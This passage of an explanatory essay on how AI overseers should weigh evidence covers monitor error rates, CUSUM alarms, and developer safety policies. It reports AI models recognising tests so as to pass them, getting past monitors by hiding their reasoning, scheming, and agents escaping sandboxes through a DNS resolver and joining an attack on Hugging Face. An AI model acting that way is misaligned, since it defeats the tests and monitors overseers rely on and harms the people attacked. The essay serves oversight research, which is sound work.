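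An overseer can wait safely while an agent runs if the agent's permission to run expires. Under such a rule, the agent stops after 1,000 actions unless a reviewer finds positive evidence that it is working properly. A missing or ambiguous result then pauses the agent, whereas under a plain alarm rule the agent would continue. Safe agents will sometimes sit idle because a reviewer is late, and the overseer should include that loss in a.

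### How informative are AI monitors?

For AI monitors, D in the cost model depends on how often they miss misbehaviour and how often they flag harmless work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for 22 language models in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They built 1,505 pairs of responses, each pairing a misbehaving response with a harmless one. The misbehaviour included unsafe answers, insecure code, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and exploiting loopholes in a task.

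Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Changing the prompt often reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The table gives both error rates for four models when prompted for a verdict alone and when prompted for a verdict with quoted evidence. The values of D follow from these rates, assuming a dangerous agent misbehaves in every output.

| Monitor | Misses and false alarms, verdict only | D | Misses and false alarms, with evidence | D |
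|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 0.21 | 25%, 50% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 0.37 | 13%, 53% | 0.26 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15%, 36% | 0.51 | 7%, 58% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 0.20 | 20%, 36% | 0.41 |

Asking for evidence reduced every model's misses. But for three of the four models it also reduced D, so a CUSUM that adds up the verdicts would take longer to raise an alarm. For those three, an overseer who chose the prompt with the lower miss rate would have picked the slower monitor.

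Real agents rarely misbehave in every output. If a dangerous agent misbehaves in one output out of ten, Gemini-2.5-Flash with the verdict-only prompt flags 41% of its outputs, against 36% for a safe agent. D then falls from 0.51 to about 0.005, and the delay at g = 5,000 grows from 17 outputs to about 1,700. When misbehaviour is rare, a high rate of false flags causes most of the delay.

These rates are probably out of date, because they come from fairly cheap models from 2024 and 2025, and an overseer in late 2026 can use much stronger ones. The results of the training experiments may hold up longer. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of insecure code. On new examples, it missed 0.3% and raised false alarms on 2.9%, but it missed 90% of the code that exploited loopholes.

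An overseer who designed a CUSUM around the first two figures would expect three flags in a row, and therefore an alarm, almost immediately. Against an agent that exploits loopholes, that run would take about 1,100 outputs on average, because each unflagged output wipes out most or all of the total. Unflagged outputs count so strongly as evidence of safety because of the monitor's excellent record on insecure code, so that record would have caused the delay.

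### Checking the probabilities

An overseer needs evidence about how reliable its own probabilities are before it can compare its chance of error with the break-even point. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, turns calibration into a pass-or-fail test for systems that forecast a quantity and state how uncertain they are. Valentin modifies the usual statistical test to fail only overconfident forecasters, since excessive caution is less dangerous, and to allow a small tolerance, because an exact test with enough data will reject a forecaster for even a trivial flaw.

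Valentin tried the tests on a year of daily temperature forecasts. The ordinary test rejected them because they were consistently a little off in one direction. The one-sided test, with a tolerance of two percentage points, passed them because the stated ranges were wide enough. He considers both verdicts legitimate for different purposes. An overseer should be careful about adopting the one-sided test, because it largely misses consistent bias, and consistently underestimating danger is the error an overseer most needs to find.

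A suitable one-sided test would take 100 systems rated 1% likely to be dangerous and reject that rating at the 5% level if four or more turned out to be dangerous. But if the true rate were 3%, the test would reject the rating only about 35% of the time. An overseer who initially saw a 20% chance that the true rate was 3% would still see a 14% chance after the rating passed the test. That is well above the break-even point for the regular reviews, so the overseer should continue them.

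Valentin also recommends grouping forecasts by stated uncertainty and testing each group separately. A forecaster that is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is lowest can still pass overall if it is too cautious elsewhere.

For systems already in use, Valentin runs an e-process that gathers evidence of overconfidence. He tested it on a simulated robot that drifted in a way its software didn't account for, with 20 runs of 500 steps at each of three strengths of drift. The e-process raised an alarm in none of the runs at the weakest drift, 3 at the middle strength and 9 at the strongest. Because it missed more than half of the runs even at the strongest drift, an overseer shouldn't take the absence of an alarm as proof that a system's probabilities are sound.

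### Alarms that people stop answering

The harm from a false alarm includes its effect on the person who must answer the next one. Hospitals have studied this more closely than AI developers have. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* is based on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses in a children's hospital. No action was required for 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The researchers timed how long nurses outside the room took to check on potentially critical alarms, and compared this with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

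| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so other causes may explain part of the pattern. It is also partly reasonable to ignore a monitor that is nearly always wrong. Still, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of 13 studies by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, also found harm to nurses' work and risks to patients.

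The cost model can include this effect. Suppose the response time grows in proportion to the frequency of false alarms, as s/g observations. The harm done while everyone waits for a response adds q × h × s/g to the loss, which has the same form as c/g. Fatigue therefore acts like a higher price for each false alarm, and the best g becomes

g = (c + qhs) × D/(qh)

If one false alarm per 1,000 observations slows the response by 100 observations, s is 100,000. The effective penalty for a false alarm doubles from 1 to 2, and the best g rises from 5,000 to 10,000. The alarm then sounds about 14 observations later, but the response to it is 10 observations faster. An overseer can estimate s by recording how long staff take to answer each alarm and how many false alarms came before it. If a program pauses the agent as soon as the alarm sounds, s is close to zero for the pause itself, but tired reviewers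 may still release a dangerous agent too readily.

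## What if the system or its developer can shape the evidence?

So far we have assumed that the system under review influences its results only by behaving as it normally would. That assumption often fails for AI. A capable model may be able to tell a test from real work and behave better during the test, and a developer that wants approval can choose which results a review board sees.

### A dangerous model that recognises the tests

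Suppose a dangerous model has a probability s of recognising the review board's tests. If it recognises them, it passes them all. Otherwise it passes each test half the time, as the board originally assumed. The probability that a dangerous model passes n tests is then

s + (1 − s) × (1/2)ⁿ

With s = 0.9, a dangerous model has a 90.01% chance of passing ten tests, while a safe model is certain to pass. Ten passes therefore lower a 10% probability of danger only to 9.1%, compared with 0.011% in the original calculation. Even a million passes would leave it at 9.1%, because the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at 0.9.

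The calculation follows Bayes' rule exactly. The board has replaced a bad likelihood with a better one and needs no discount or cap. As before, it can approve a model only if at most 1 in 11 dangerous models pass all ten tests, which limits s to about 9%.

Most of the damage comes from the assumption that the model recognises all of the tests or none. If it had a separate 90% chance of recognising each one, it would pass each test 95% of the time, and the board could approve it after 47 passes.

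A failed test is still strong evidence of danger. Suppose safe models fail one test in a thousand, and so do dangerous models that recognise the tests. When dangerous models that don't recognise the tests are also counted, one failed test is about 51 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and it raises a 10% probability of danger to 85%. The tests can still catch about one dangerous model in ten, but a pass isn't enough to clear a model that the board would otherwise hold.

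### What laboratories have measured

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rate of such awareness as significant and notes that the model does not always put it into words. A later version, Mythos 5.2, seems more aware. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports an Anthropic audit of the models' internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

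Training may encourage this. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), a press account of work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes successive versions of one model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of cases where the model remarked that it seemed to be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The board needs to know s, how often a dangerous model recognises the tests and passes *because* it recognises them. None of these percentages measures that, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

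In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If dangerous models behaved like Fable 5.2 on the board's tests, they would pass 66% of tests without the line and 93% with it. The board would then need 6 clean passes without the line and 34 with it.

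A model's beliefs about an evaluation can also make it look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the evaluation's purpose wrongly. An overseer therefore can't assume that test results always overstate how well a model behaves in real use.

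Monitoring after approval faces a related problem. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others to oversee. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news account of that work, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and in simulations they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*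 (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale, although it relies on two measures that it calls imperfect.

### Counting only the failures

If the board can't put any limit on s, it can keep a set of probabilities that allows every value of s from 0 to 1. After ten passes, the probability of danger then ranges from 0.011% (if the model never recognises the tests) to 10% (if it always does). The passes lower the bottom of the range but leave the top at the original 10%. Starting from that same 10%, one failure would raise the top to 98% and leave the bottom unchanged.

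A model might also recognise some tests and miss others, in a pattern nobody can predict. In the worst case, it recognised exactly the tests it passed. The top of the range then follows a one-sided rule:

upper odds of danger = prior odds × the product of max(1, likelihood ratio) over all results

This is a clipped likelihood ratio with a floor of 1 and no cap. A pass leaves the upper odds unchanged, while a failure multiplies them by its full likelihood ratio. A board that acts on the upper probability can therefore use these tests to reject a model but never to approve one. If the upper probability starts above the board's 1% threshold, something other than these tests has to bring it below.

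The rule also makes every false failure permanent, because no later pass can offset it. If safe models fail one test in a thousand, 63% of them will fail at least once in a thousand tests. The problem is much worse with a noisy monitor. The program flags 1% of a safe agent's actions, and each flag multiplies the odds that the agent is unsafe by 5.5. After about 300 actions, a safe agent will have three flags, which together multiply the odds by 166. CUSUM would let the unflagged actions in between lower its total, which is right when the agent can't choose which actions go unflagged.

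The one-sided rule is therefore best suited to a small number of carefully graded tests. The board also needs a way to withdraw a mistaken failure. Running a known safe model on the suspect harness is a good check, because the model under review can't control the result.

Hsu and Arnesen's result is also a reason for caution about failed tests. If safe models fail 5% of tests because they misread the purpose, a failure is at most 10 times as likely from a dangerous model, rather than 500 times. A board that still multiplied the odds that a model is dangerous by 500 would reject many safe models that had only misunderstood the test.

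### What could make passes count again?

The board needs reason to believe that s is small. If it can show that recognising a test rarely changes what models do, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance, it doesn't have to stop them from recognising tests. Suppose 90% of dangerous models recognise the tests, but only one in twenty of those behaves better as a result. Then s is 4.5%, and ten passes lower the probability of danger to about 0.5%, which is enough for approval.

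The OpenAI experiments that 钟 describes suggest one way to measure this. The researchers trained two copies of a model on documents about how graders behave. One copy's documents described graders as preferring a harmless feature, such as a style of programming, and the other's described the opposite preference. The difference in how often the two copies used the feature showed how far their behaviour followed their beliefs about the grader. That difference grew during training, but it stayed near zero when the researchers instead set users' preferences against the developer's.

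An overseer can run such a check without knowing whether the model is dangerous. But whether a model follows a grader's taste in programming may not predict whether it hides a dangerous tendency. The result also applies only to the model tested. If peralice's figures are right, a board that measured invariance on Fable 5.1 and assumed it held for the next release, Fable 5.2, would have been wrong.

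Tests that look exactly like real work avoid the problem. By the board's original arithmetic, four passes on tests that no model could recognise would be enough, but recognisable tests would never be, however many the model passed. OpenAI includes simulated deployment among its methods. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the gap between evaluations and production directly, to judge how well evaluations predict behaviour in production. Records of real use have drawbacks too, because a dangerous model may rarely get an opportunity to do harm, and any harm it does is real.

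A developer can also argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, whatever its intentions. Inability can be easier to establish than good intentions, but failure at a dangerous task is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) examines arguments of this kind and concludes that many of the assumptions they require had not yet been confidently met. In 2026, UK AISI reported that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

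### How much should a clean record reassure anyone?

Informed people disagree about this, most clearly about scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its overseers. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a 25% probability that an AI would perform well in training in order to gain power later, if it is goal-directed, sophisticated enough to do this, and trained by standard methods.

Ryan Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* (2025) sets out in numbers how he expects to change his mind. This is useful for an overseer because anyone who writes down the weight of a finding before seeing it can't quietly adjust that weight to suit the conclusion.

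*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a later post replying mainly to Carlsmith, gives a lower figure of about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Its author might have guessed roughly 25% in 2022. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 15% applies to a different group of AIs and allows for whatever precautions developers take.

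The main evidence is that models such as DeepSeek r1 can reason at length and know a lot about how developers train AI, yet show no sign of scheming in their written reasoning during ordinary training. The post suggests several explanations. These models learned most of what they know from human text, which very rarely describes helpful people who secretly scheme while working hard on mathematics problems. The same network produces both the short answers and the long reasoning, so good behaviour in one probably carries over to the other. Most of the training teaches the model how to solve problems, which gives it little reason to guess how its graders work.

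Moving from 25% to 15% changes the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. The post therefore gives this whole body of evidence about as much weight as the review board gave one clean pass.

A critic who commented on the post would give r1's clean reasoning less weight. The critic pointed to an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about what its graders wanted, and suggested that r1 doesn't scheme only because it doesn't yet work over long enough periods to have hidden aims. The author replied that the OpenAI examples came from settings that encouraged such behaviour, and limited the claim to ordinary training. If the critic is right about r1, it would be about as likely to reason cleanly whether or not later AIs will scheme. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the probability should stay near 25%.

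A board that started at 25% would need six clean passes on the original tests, and one that started at 15% would need five, so the disagreement about the starting figure makes a difference of one test. How likely a scheming model is to pass the tests matters far more, since with s = 0.9 neither board could ever approve. The post helps narrow disagreement about that likelihood by giving probabilities for six predictions that experiments could check. For example, it gives a 75% chance that training like r1's would fail to remove scheming from a model that already had it.

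### Developers who choose what to report

A developer can weaken evidence without the model's help. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a dangerous model, runs the board's four tests on each, and submits one that passes all four. Each version has a 1 in 16 chance of passing, so the developer has about a 72% chance of finding one if the results are independent. Four passes then lower a 10% probability of danger only to 7.5%, instead of the 0.7% they would justify if the developer had tested a single version. A Bayesian board can correct for this if it knows about the other 19 versions, so it should require developers to register tests before they run them.

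A developer that knows the truth and can shade what it says is harder to deal with. Bervoets and colleagues cite De Clippel and Zhang (2022) and Lee and co-authors (2023), who show that a receiver who departs from Bayes' rule can sometimes get more information out of a sender. Lee and co-authors use the mixing rule, which moves a belief only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior, in a classic model of cheap talk, where the sender loses nothing by sending a message and nobody can verify it.

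For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows the value. The board wants restrictions as strict as the danger, while the developer wants them 0.3 lower. The developer can say only "high" or "low". A Bayesian board learns nothing from this report. Whatever cutoff the board assumes between "high" and "low", a developer whose model is just above it prefers to say "low". If the board allows for this by assuming a higher cutoff, the developer says "low" more often still, until it always does.

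Now suppose the developer knows that the board moves only halfway from its starting estimate of 0.5 towards the Bayesian answer. The board responds more mildly to an admission of high danger, so the developer is willing to make one when the danger is above 0.9. The board sets its restrictions at 0.725 after "high" and 0.475 after "low". It underreacts to each message, but its average squared error still falls from 0.083 to 0.066 because the messages now carry information.

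The same thing can happen when the developer designs the test. Suppose the developer must report the result honestly and the board knows how the test works. The developer wants as many approvals as possible, so it builds a test that passes every safe model and as many dangerous ones as the board will tolerate. The table shows this for the board's 10% prior, with a loss of 99 units from a miss and 1 from a false alarm.

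| Board's rule | Dangerous models that pass the developer's test | Board's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, 1% threshold | 1 in 11 | 0.90 |
| Moves 95% of the way to the Bayesian posterior | 1 in 21 | 0.47 |
| Moves 90% of the way | None | 0 |
| Moves less than 90% of the way | No test can persuade the board | 0.90 |
| Bayes' rule, but with a binding 0.1% threshold | 1 in 111 | 0.09 |

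The Bayesian board gains nothing from the test, because it would also expect to lose 0.9 units if it held every model. The developer has chosen a test that lowers the posterior to exactly 1%, where approving and holding are equally good. If the board updates a little less on the result, the developer has to build a better test. But if it updates much less, no test can persuade it, and it holds all the safe models.

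These gains depend on the developer responding to the board's rule. If the test is fixed and passes 1 dangerous model in 16, as the board's four tests do, a Bayesian board approves after a pass and expects to lose 0.62 units. A board that moves only 95% of the way to the Bayesian estimate still puts the probability of danger at about 1.2% after a pass, so it holds every model and expects to lose 0.9 units. Slow updating also achieves nothing if the developer doesn't know about it or doesn't believe the board will stick to it. Nor can it improve tests that the model recognises, unless the developer can build better ones.

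### A standard announced in advance

The last row of the table suggests that a board can get most of the benefit more transparently by keeping its beliefs Bayesian and announcing a stricter threshold that it is bound to follow. It can then report an honest probability to everyone else who needs one.

Sticking to the announcement is the hard part. Suppose a model looks safe and arrives with a posterior of 0.5%. Approving it now has a lower expected loss for the board than holding it, and a developer that expects the board to give in will supply only a 1% test. The board would have to hold the model anyway, or developers will not believe its next announcement. Someone outside the board could check that it has followed its rule, or the rule could impose a delay before any exception takes effect. The thresholds in companies' own safety policies create similar incentives.

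If the board publishes the test questions along with the standard, a developer can train its model to do well on those particular questions. The board should announce how strong the evidence must be and how it will count failures, but keep the questions secret.

### Terms that a weak applicant would refuse

A board can also choose its standard so that developers with dangerous models have no reason to apply. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies this problem for regulators in general, with drug approval as its main example. The regulator announces a cost of entry and a schedule of rewards. The applicant, which knows more about its product than the regulator, decides whether to pay. If it pays, it runs the trial and collects a reward based on the results.

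An ordinary error limit can fail to deter a developer from seeking approval for a model it knows is dangerous. Suppose a trial costs the developer 1 unit, approval is worth 50 units, and the regulator wrongly approves 5% of dangerous models. A 5% chance of gaining 50 units is worth 2.5 units on average, which is more than the trial costs, so the developer has a financial reason to apply. The regulator would have to cut the wrongful approval rate to 2% to eliminate the expected profit.

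The general condition uses e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. Here, the claim is that the model is dangerous. Chugg and colleagues credit Bates and co-authors with showing that a one-off trial deters every weak applicant if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-value. Chugg and colleagues extend this result to trials that either side can stop early. If the regulator pays the whole reward at the end, the terms deter weak applicants exactly when that ratio is an e-process, meaning that it is an e-value under any stopping rule. The regulator doesn't need to know the applicant's strategy.

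In the board's case, a dangerous model passes each test half the time, so a fair bet against danger doubles with every pass and loses everything at a failure. Starting from 1, the bet is worth 32 after five passes and 64 after six. If the board approves after five passes, the developer of a dangerous model has a 1 in 32 chance of winning 50 units. That chance is worth about 1.56 units, more than the entry cost of 1. Requiring six passes reduces its value to 0.78, so the developer should not enter.

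The regulator can also grant approval in stages. Suppose it grants a reward r when the evidence first reaches a level a. By Ville's inequality, a weak applicant has at most a 1/a chance of getting there, so the stage is worth at most r/a to it on average. The sum of r/a over all the stages must not exceed the entry cost. For example, if a limited release is worth 8 units and comes after four passes, when the bet stands at 16, it uses up 8/16, half of the entry cost. A full release after six passes can then be worth up to 32 units more, because 32/64 uses up the other half. The regulator never has to withdraw a stage it has granted, because the sum already allows for evidence that reaches a level and later falls back.

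Under these terms, the evidence required depends on how much approval is worth to the developer, not on how much harm the system could do, so the board should also apply its own threshold. The extra evidence is modest if the tests are good. If approval is worth a million times the cost of the trial, the system needs 20 passes on the board's tests, or 132 if dangerous models pass each test 90% of the time. Chugg and colleagues also mention work that uses similar tests in contracts to protect customers from an AI provider that secretly switches them to a worse model.

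The terms deter only developers that know or suspect that their model is dangerous. Developers with no such suspicion will still apply, but if their model is dangerous, it has only a 1 in 64 chance of passing six tests. The contract must also cover every trial, because a developer that tests 20 versions in private and enters only the best one avoids most of the entry cost.

A model that recognises the tests changes these results greatly. With s = 0.9, a dangerous model passes six tests about 90% of the time, so its developer can expect to win 45 units by spending 1. A fair bet against danger would then grow to at most 1.11 times its starting amount, however many tests the model passed. To deter that developer, the regulator would have to limit the value of an approval to 1.11 times the cost of the trial.

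## Which cautious rules do AI developers use?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies define capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon, and specify the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Neither company publishes priors, likelihood ratios or losses when it decides what to do with a model. Developers can still be cautious in the probability they assign, how they update it, or the threshold they set for acting. In practice, they have mostly been cautious in where they place the burden of proof, which determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

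A burden of proof is compatible with Bayes' rule. The review board started with a 10% probability of danger and an action threshold of 1%, so it held the model until the tests showed it was safe enough. With the same prior and a threshold of 50%, it would have approved the model unless the tests showed it was dangerous. A written burden of proof helps when nobody has calculated a probability, because staff still know what to do by default.

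### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without knowing whether the model was capable enough to need them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and every earlier model had run under the second level, ASL-2. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers who might seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or try to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

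Anthropic explained that the policy required the higher level for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and for any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. It had determined that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. It had not determined whether Opus 4 did, although it had ruled out the need for anything stricter. The policy was cautious because it placed the burden of proof on showing that a model did not need the higher level.

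A Bayesian could have made the same decision. Given the review board's losses, a developer should activate the safeguards at any probability above 1%, and "we can't rule it out" fairly describes most of those probabilities. An overseer who has a range of probabilities and acts on the highest one would also activate them.

Anthropic expected its new classifiers, which screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content, to need a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes to block legitimate requests. To block fewer of them, Anthropic made the screening narrow. It targets extended help with weapons and does not try to stop a user from learning the chemical formula for sarin. The security work also required more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Acting early gave staff practice with the safeguards before a model definitely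 needed them, so some of the effort is useful even if the model turns out not to need them.

Such a rule is hard to apply because the developer must decide what counts as "sufficiently far below". Anthropic (2023) has kept a public log of changes to the policy since its first version. In October 2024 it recorded that the old policy had called for a sixfold margin in scale, but that the company's evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that margin. The company could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques, so it had applied the rule by judgement, using observation and rough predictions.

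### OpenAI's assumption that new models are High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well, even if the company has no plans to deploy it.

OpenAI has often acted before it was sure that a model had reached a capability level. In June 2025, it described stronger safeguards for biology as its models approached the High level. By December, the company was assuming that new models might pose a High risk and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025). The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity followed in February 2026.

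This is again a burden of proof, applied to a series of models. Suppose one new model in five really is High. If the developer safeguards them all, it takes four needless precautions for each necessary one. That is still better than safeguarding none if a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless precaution. Testing each model first may be better still, but only if the tests are good and the delay is short.

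If a developer treats every new model as High, the label means only that nobody has shown the model to be lower, and a regulator can't use it to tell which of two such models is more capable. This becomes a problem if someone mistakes the assumption for a finding. An inflated probability of danger causes the same problem when several teams rely on it. A developer can avoid this by publishing its actual estimate next to the label.

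Needless precautions also do harm in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers use much the same skills. OpenAI accepts that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely limiting defensive work. A false alarm can therefore stop a defender from finding and repairing security flaws.

### The hold on Astra

Informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the threshold has a written definition. OpenAI's framework defines a Critical model partly by its ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox during testing, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed the Critical threshold.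 OpenAI later described a different model, Astra, as its first at that level, so it had not classed the model behind the attack as Critical.

On August 7, OpenAI announced its concern about its then-unreleased model Astra. Based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

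The attack and the evaluations together led to a broader slowdown. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and look for evidence of alignment. Here too, the caution lay in the burden of proof. The smaller runs correspond to the doctor's extra test in the medical threshold model.

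OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A pause also loses useful work. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, noted that the long-running model whose internal use OpenAI had suspended earlier had helped disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

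OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

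The hold ended just as the evidence of dangerous capability became conclusive. A Bayesian could also have resumed training then, because the probability of harm depends on both whether the model is capable of it and whether the safeguards fail. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had first thought that Astra was 50% likely to be Critical and that its safeguards would fail in 10% of such cases. The probability of harm would then have been 5%. If OpenAI had later become certain that Astra was Critical but cut the chance of failure to 0.5%, the probability of harm would have fallen to 0.5%, below a threshold of 1%.

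The decision then depends on the evidence about safeguards. OpenAI built decoy tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Both are large improvements, but Astra would also have left the decoys alone if it had recognised them.

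OpenAI then released Astra with stronger protections, which it describes in its safety overview for the launch. At first, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The company warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Fortune (2026) reported that defensive cybersecurity was a sales priority, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep such interruptions rare.

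### The September escape

On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent did this through a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. The agent already had access to the resolver and found that it could send queries out through it.

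OpenAI had reasoned that the agent could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break the system.

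In this case, the reason for caution was a higher probability that the controls were flawed. All the runs shared the same controls, so one escape was a reason to stop every run. Suppose OpenAI had previously put the chance of serious undiscovered gaps in its network controls at 5%, and that an escape within a month was 50% likely with such gaps and 1% likely without them. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of serious gaps to 72%.

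Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown failed. Detection took less than a tenth of the 165-minute delay, so a monitor twice as fast would have saved only about 7 minutes.

OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, announced in August, also depends on a prompt response. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose that 5 in 100 such alerts are real, and that staff clear 80% of the false ones in time but never clear a real one by mistake. That leaves 24 alerts, of which 5 (21%) are real. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that probability easily justifies a pause. The rule is cautious and fully consistent with Bayesian updating,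 but it only protects people if the command to stop works.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This does not include the time needed to notice a problem. With detection as fast as in September, such a stop would have cut the total delay from 165 minutes to about 16.

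OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Without this documentation, the run would stop, as it would if a permission expired. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

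### Why Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than a duty to pause. Version 3.3 followed in May.

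The thresholds had become hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

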